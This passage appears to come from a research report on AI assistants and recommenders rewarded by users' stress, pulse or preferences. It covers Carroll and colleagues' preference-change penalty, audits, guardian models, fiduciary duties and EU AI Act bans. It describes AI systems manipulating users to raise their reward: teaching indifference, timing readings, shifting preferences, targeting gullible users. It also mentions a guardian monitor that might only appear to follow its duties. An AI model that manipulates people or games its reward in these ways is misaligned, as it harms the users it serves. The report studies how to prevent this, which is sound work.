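The assistant also gets no reward for soothing a user who wants to be soothed. If she asks for quiet music after a funeral, it gets the same reward whether it plays the music or ignores her. The developers could give her a separate music button that doesn't affect the reward. If they instead rewarded the assistant for answering such requests, it would have an incentive to get her to make more of them.

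Finally, the assistant doesn't avoid a route just because the route earns nothing extra. If the assistant writes to a user constantly while rearranging her work, she may come to depend on it, and the rule doesn't count that harm, just as it doesn't count the benefit. A developer who wants to prevent such effects has to measure and penalize them.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

Carroll and colleagues propose such a penalty in their 2022 paper on recommenders. It requires a model of how users' preferences change, so they train a neural network on records of what a recommender offered and what people chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and a separate formula uses that estimate to predict her next choice. Developers can then simulate how her preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone uses it.

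They also need some idea of which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They choose two reference points they consider fairly safe, which are the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. The new recommender then maximises the average of

r(present preferences) + ν₁ r(initial preferences) + ν₂ r(preferences under random recommendations).

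Each r measures how much the user would value the item she chose under those preferences. The weights of the two reference points are ν₁ and ν₂. A recommender that leads a user to love what she used to hate scores high on the first term and low on the others.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences are positions on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees, but their choices are more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can score higher by moving them there. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight. The table shows the results when the recommender trained directly on the simulated users, which they call oracle training.

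| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pleased users after it had changed them, but they would have found its choices worthless before the change. Adding the penalty made its choices suit users by all three standards.

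As expected, the penalized recommender scored well on the last two measures, since it was trained on them. The drop of about 30 per cent in its score by users' preferences at the time is more informative. That seems like a lot for a company that earns money from engagement, although Carroll and colleagues call it slight.

A company could not safely run this training on real people, so the researchers repeated it inside the learned model. The penalized recommender then scored 5.48 by the true users' preferences at the time and 5.61 by their initial ones, nearly as high as before. The model overestimated the unpenalized recommender trained inside it, giving it a total of 7.17 over the three measures when the true total was 3.36. Still, it ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones.

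This is encouraging, but the simulated users were simple, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. They also had to assume a formula for how preferences produce choices. Real people's preferences may depend on beliefs about the world that would take far more data to learn.

The penalty can work for the office assistant if the accountant rates her days. In the example from the discussion of acceptable change, a lighter workload earned 60 a day by either standard, while indifference earned 80 by her new standard and 10 by her old one. Suppose her attitude changes at once and would otherwise have stayed the same. If both reference points have weight ν, then:

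- **Reducing her workload** earns 60 + 120ν a day.
- **Teaching indifference** earns 80 + 20ν a day.

The assistant does better by reducing her workload whenever ν is above 0.2.

This is harder with a wristband. A developer can ask how the accountant's former self would have rated a day, but the wristband records only her current pulse. The developer would have to predict what her stress would have been if she still cared, which again requires a causal model.

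Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also leaves the assistant free to play quiet music, because music doesn't change what the accountant wants from her job. That is good when she needs comfort, but not when the assistant uses music instead of reducing her workload. The penalty doesn't address timed readings either, and like the initial reward objective, it can discourage good therapy.

### Simpler design choices

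Developers can also limit steering without modelling how a person changes. Researchers have built systems that follow most of the choices below, but they usually tested whether the systems worked. They seldom compared versions with and without the safeguard to see which steered users more.

A developer can **use the reading only as information**, not as a reward, as Affective Agent does with its stress estimate. The developer then has to reward something else. Affective Agent rewarded decisions that a simulator marked as correct, which moved the problem to whoever designed the simulator. Removing the reward also doesn't remove every bias, as the extra body-related suggestions in the MEM-STRESS trial showed.

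One method is to **learn the reward in advance**, as Kim's robot arm did from old recordings. An office assistant could train on a fixed model that predicts stress from hours, tasks and deadlines. If the model's inputs included no messages or music, soothing the accountant would not increase the assistant's reward. The recordings would have to predate the assistant, so that its soothing didn't distort them. The assistant could still exploit the model's mistakes, for instance by merging ten tasks into one. Updating the model from the accountant's later readings would also bring back the incentive to influence her, as it would for a recommender.

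Limiting a system to a few actions, as SensEmo and PulseRide did, is probably the most dependable of these safeguards when the remaining actions can't affect a person's mind much. But Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender learned to polarize its users with only three kinds of source, so a short list of actions is not enough by itself.

**The user could set the target.** The accountant might ask for a stress reading of 40 rather than the lowest possible one. If readings below 40 earn nothing extra, the assistant can earn at most 60 points a day. Over 30 days, teaching her indifference then earns 1,725 points, fixing the workload earns 1,740, and soothing her or timing the reading earns 1,800. The limit removes the extra reward for the deepest change, but the two superficial methods now earn the most. The assistant could also gain by persuading her to choose an easier target.

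**An audit should use measures kept out of the system's training.** Choksi and colleagues' quiz did this, because the tutor could not raise its reward by improving quiz scores. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was a poor audit because it relied on the same kind of user ratings as the training. An audit should also report results for individual people, since an average can hide harm to the 2 per cent who are most susceptible. The company must not use the results to choose between versions. If it tests 20 assistants every quarter and copies those with the best results, the audit becomes part of the training.

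An audit can show whether the other safeguards are working, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Someone also has to act on the result, and a company that profits from the system may be unwilling to.

### A duty of loyalty

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, to act for another person's benefit. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want similar duties for AI that reads brain signals. They are concerned with large models that learn general patterns from many brain recordings and interpret a user's signals in real time. A user can't check whether such a model has interpreted her signals correctly, and it may act within milliseconds, before she can object.

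They also point out that the technology is available outside hospitals. Two headbands already on sale monitor EEG during sleep and play sounds intended to influence brain activity.

One proposal sets out three duties. Loyalty means putting the user's welfare above profit and the interests of third parties. Care includes testing, monitoring and support for the user's ability to make her own decisions. Confidentiality limits who receives her brain data.

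To carry out these duties, Bhattacharjee and colleagues would add a separate "guardian model" that checks every proposed action and blocks or redirects those that break the rules. Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train it by judging its decisions in simulated cases. Suppose a paralysed user controls a robotic arm, and the system detects brain activity that precedes her conscious decision to reach. The system could use that activity to make the arm more responsive, but it would have to wait for her decision before moving the arm.

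The proposal includes checks for gradual drift. For example, when a sensor wears out, a model may fill in the missing signal and eventually start inventing data rather than recovering it. A system rewarded for pleasant readings would benefit from inventing data that indicates calm, so these checks could catch some ways of changing the reading.

Nobody has shown that a guardian model would catch subtle steering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a guardian could learn to satisfy its trainers without really following the duties, and that an overly cautious one would block useful actions. A guardian could also miss steering that sounds like ordinary advice, as the booking chatbot's filter did.

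A duty of loyalty helps with one part of the office case. The employer pays for the assistant and may prefer calming the accountant to reducing her workload, but a loyal assistant would have to put her interests first. However, the duty doesn't define those interests, and a loyal friend and a manipulative assistant might both tell her to care less about deadlines.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also draft a law that would bar companies handling neural data from using it in a way that "conflicts with the Consumer's best interests". This would help with an EEG headset but probably not with a wristband that measures pulse, although both can supply the same kind of reward. They add that companies need a reason to comply, and suggest legal forms such as the public benefit corporation, which can put users' interests in its charter. Flourish, the companion app without manipulative farewells, belongs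 to such a corporation, but one app is weak evidence that this legal form prevents manipulation.

### A ban on persuasion loops

Rosenberg would go further and ban some systems. The argument concerns AI that influences a person, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats these steps until it achieves its aim. In one example, a man wearing augmented-reality glasses in a coffeehouse overhears a simulated couple praising their new car. A car company has paid for the couple, who talk more about performance when his eyes or breathing show interest in the engine.

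Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI works to become more persuasive. Users should also know when a device is monitoring their emotions, and the use of that data should be limited.

The case for a ban seems strong when a sponsor sets the aim and the target doesn't know about it. It is weaker for a system meant to help the person it monitors. An AI tutor that notices confusion and tries another explanation follows the same four steps. A law would have to separate teaching from persuasion, and a tutor does some of both.

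A ban on real-time loops would also not cover slower ones. A company could collect reactions for a month, train a new model on them and release it. That model would not need to adjust during a conversation, because it would already have learned in training which responses get the desired reactions. The chatbots trained on user approval learned this way, between rounds of conversation.

### What European law forbids

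The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI and some emotion recognition since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets several conditions:

- It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
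- As a result, she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" help the ban cover learning systems, since a company may never have intended the distortion. But it is unclear whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if a system found it by trial and error. The ban also concerns decisions, so an assistant that keeps the accountant calm while her work piles up would probably not break it. If the assistant lied to her about the quarterly figures and she lost her job for ignoring them, the case for a violation would be much stronger.

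Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It does not cover gullibility alone, although Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out gullible users.

Article 5(1)(f) is more directly relevant because it bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act prohibitions February 2025* includes stress and tiredness among the states that employers may not infer from biometric data. The office assistant therefore appears illegal in the EU, unless its developers can show a medical or safety purpose. Recital 44, an explanatory passage reproduced by DATUREX, limits the exception to systems sold strictly for such purposes and gives therapeutic use as an example. A general aim of reducing accountants'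 stress probably doesn't qualify. The same restriction would apply to SensEmo in a European university.

Developers might try to avoid the ban by using data that isn't biometric. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Act defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data, although the ban itself doesn't use the defined term. An assistant that estimated stress from the wording of emails might therefore fall outside the ban.

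Developers might also avoid naming an emotion. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the European Commission's guidelines allow a system to detect a smile but treat concluding that the person is happy as emotion recognition. A system rewarded for smiles or a slow pulse would have much the same incentive to steer people as one rewarded for "happiness" or "low stress". It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept the distinction in such a case. Germany's Federal Network Agency notes in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the guidelines are not binding.

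The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* confirms that the amended text keeps the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But about a year after the Act's bans began, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

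Emotion recognition is generally legal outside workplaces and education. The Act classes it as high-risk, which will bring requirements including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027. The Act also requires telling people that a system is reading their emotions.

Recital 44 justifies the ban by the unequal power between employers and workers and the intrusiveness of the technology. The ban therefore depends mainly on where a company uses a system and what the system infers, rather than on whether the system is rewarded for changing the user's state. It appears to cover Affective Agent, which uses stress only as information, if an employer installs it in an engineer's office, but it does not cover an app that the engineer uses at home for her own purposes, even if the app's only reward is a lower stress reading.
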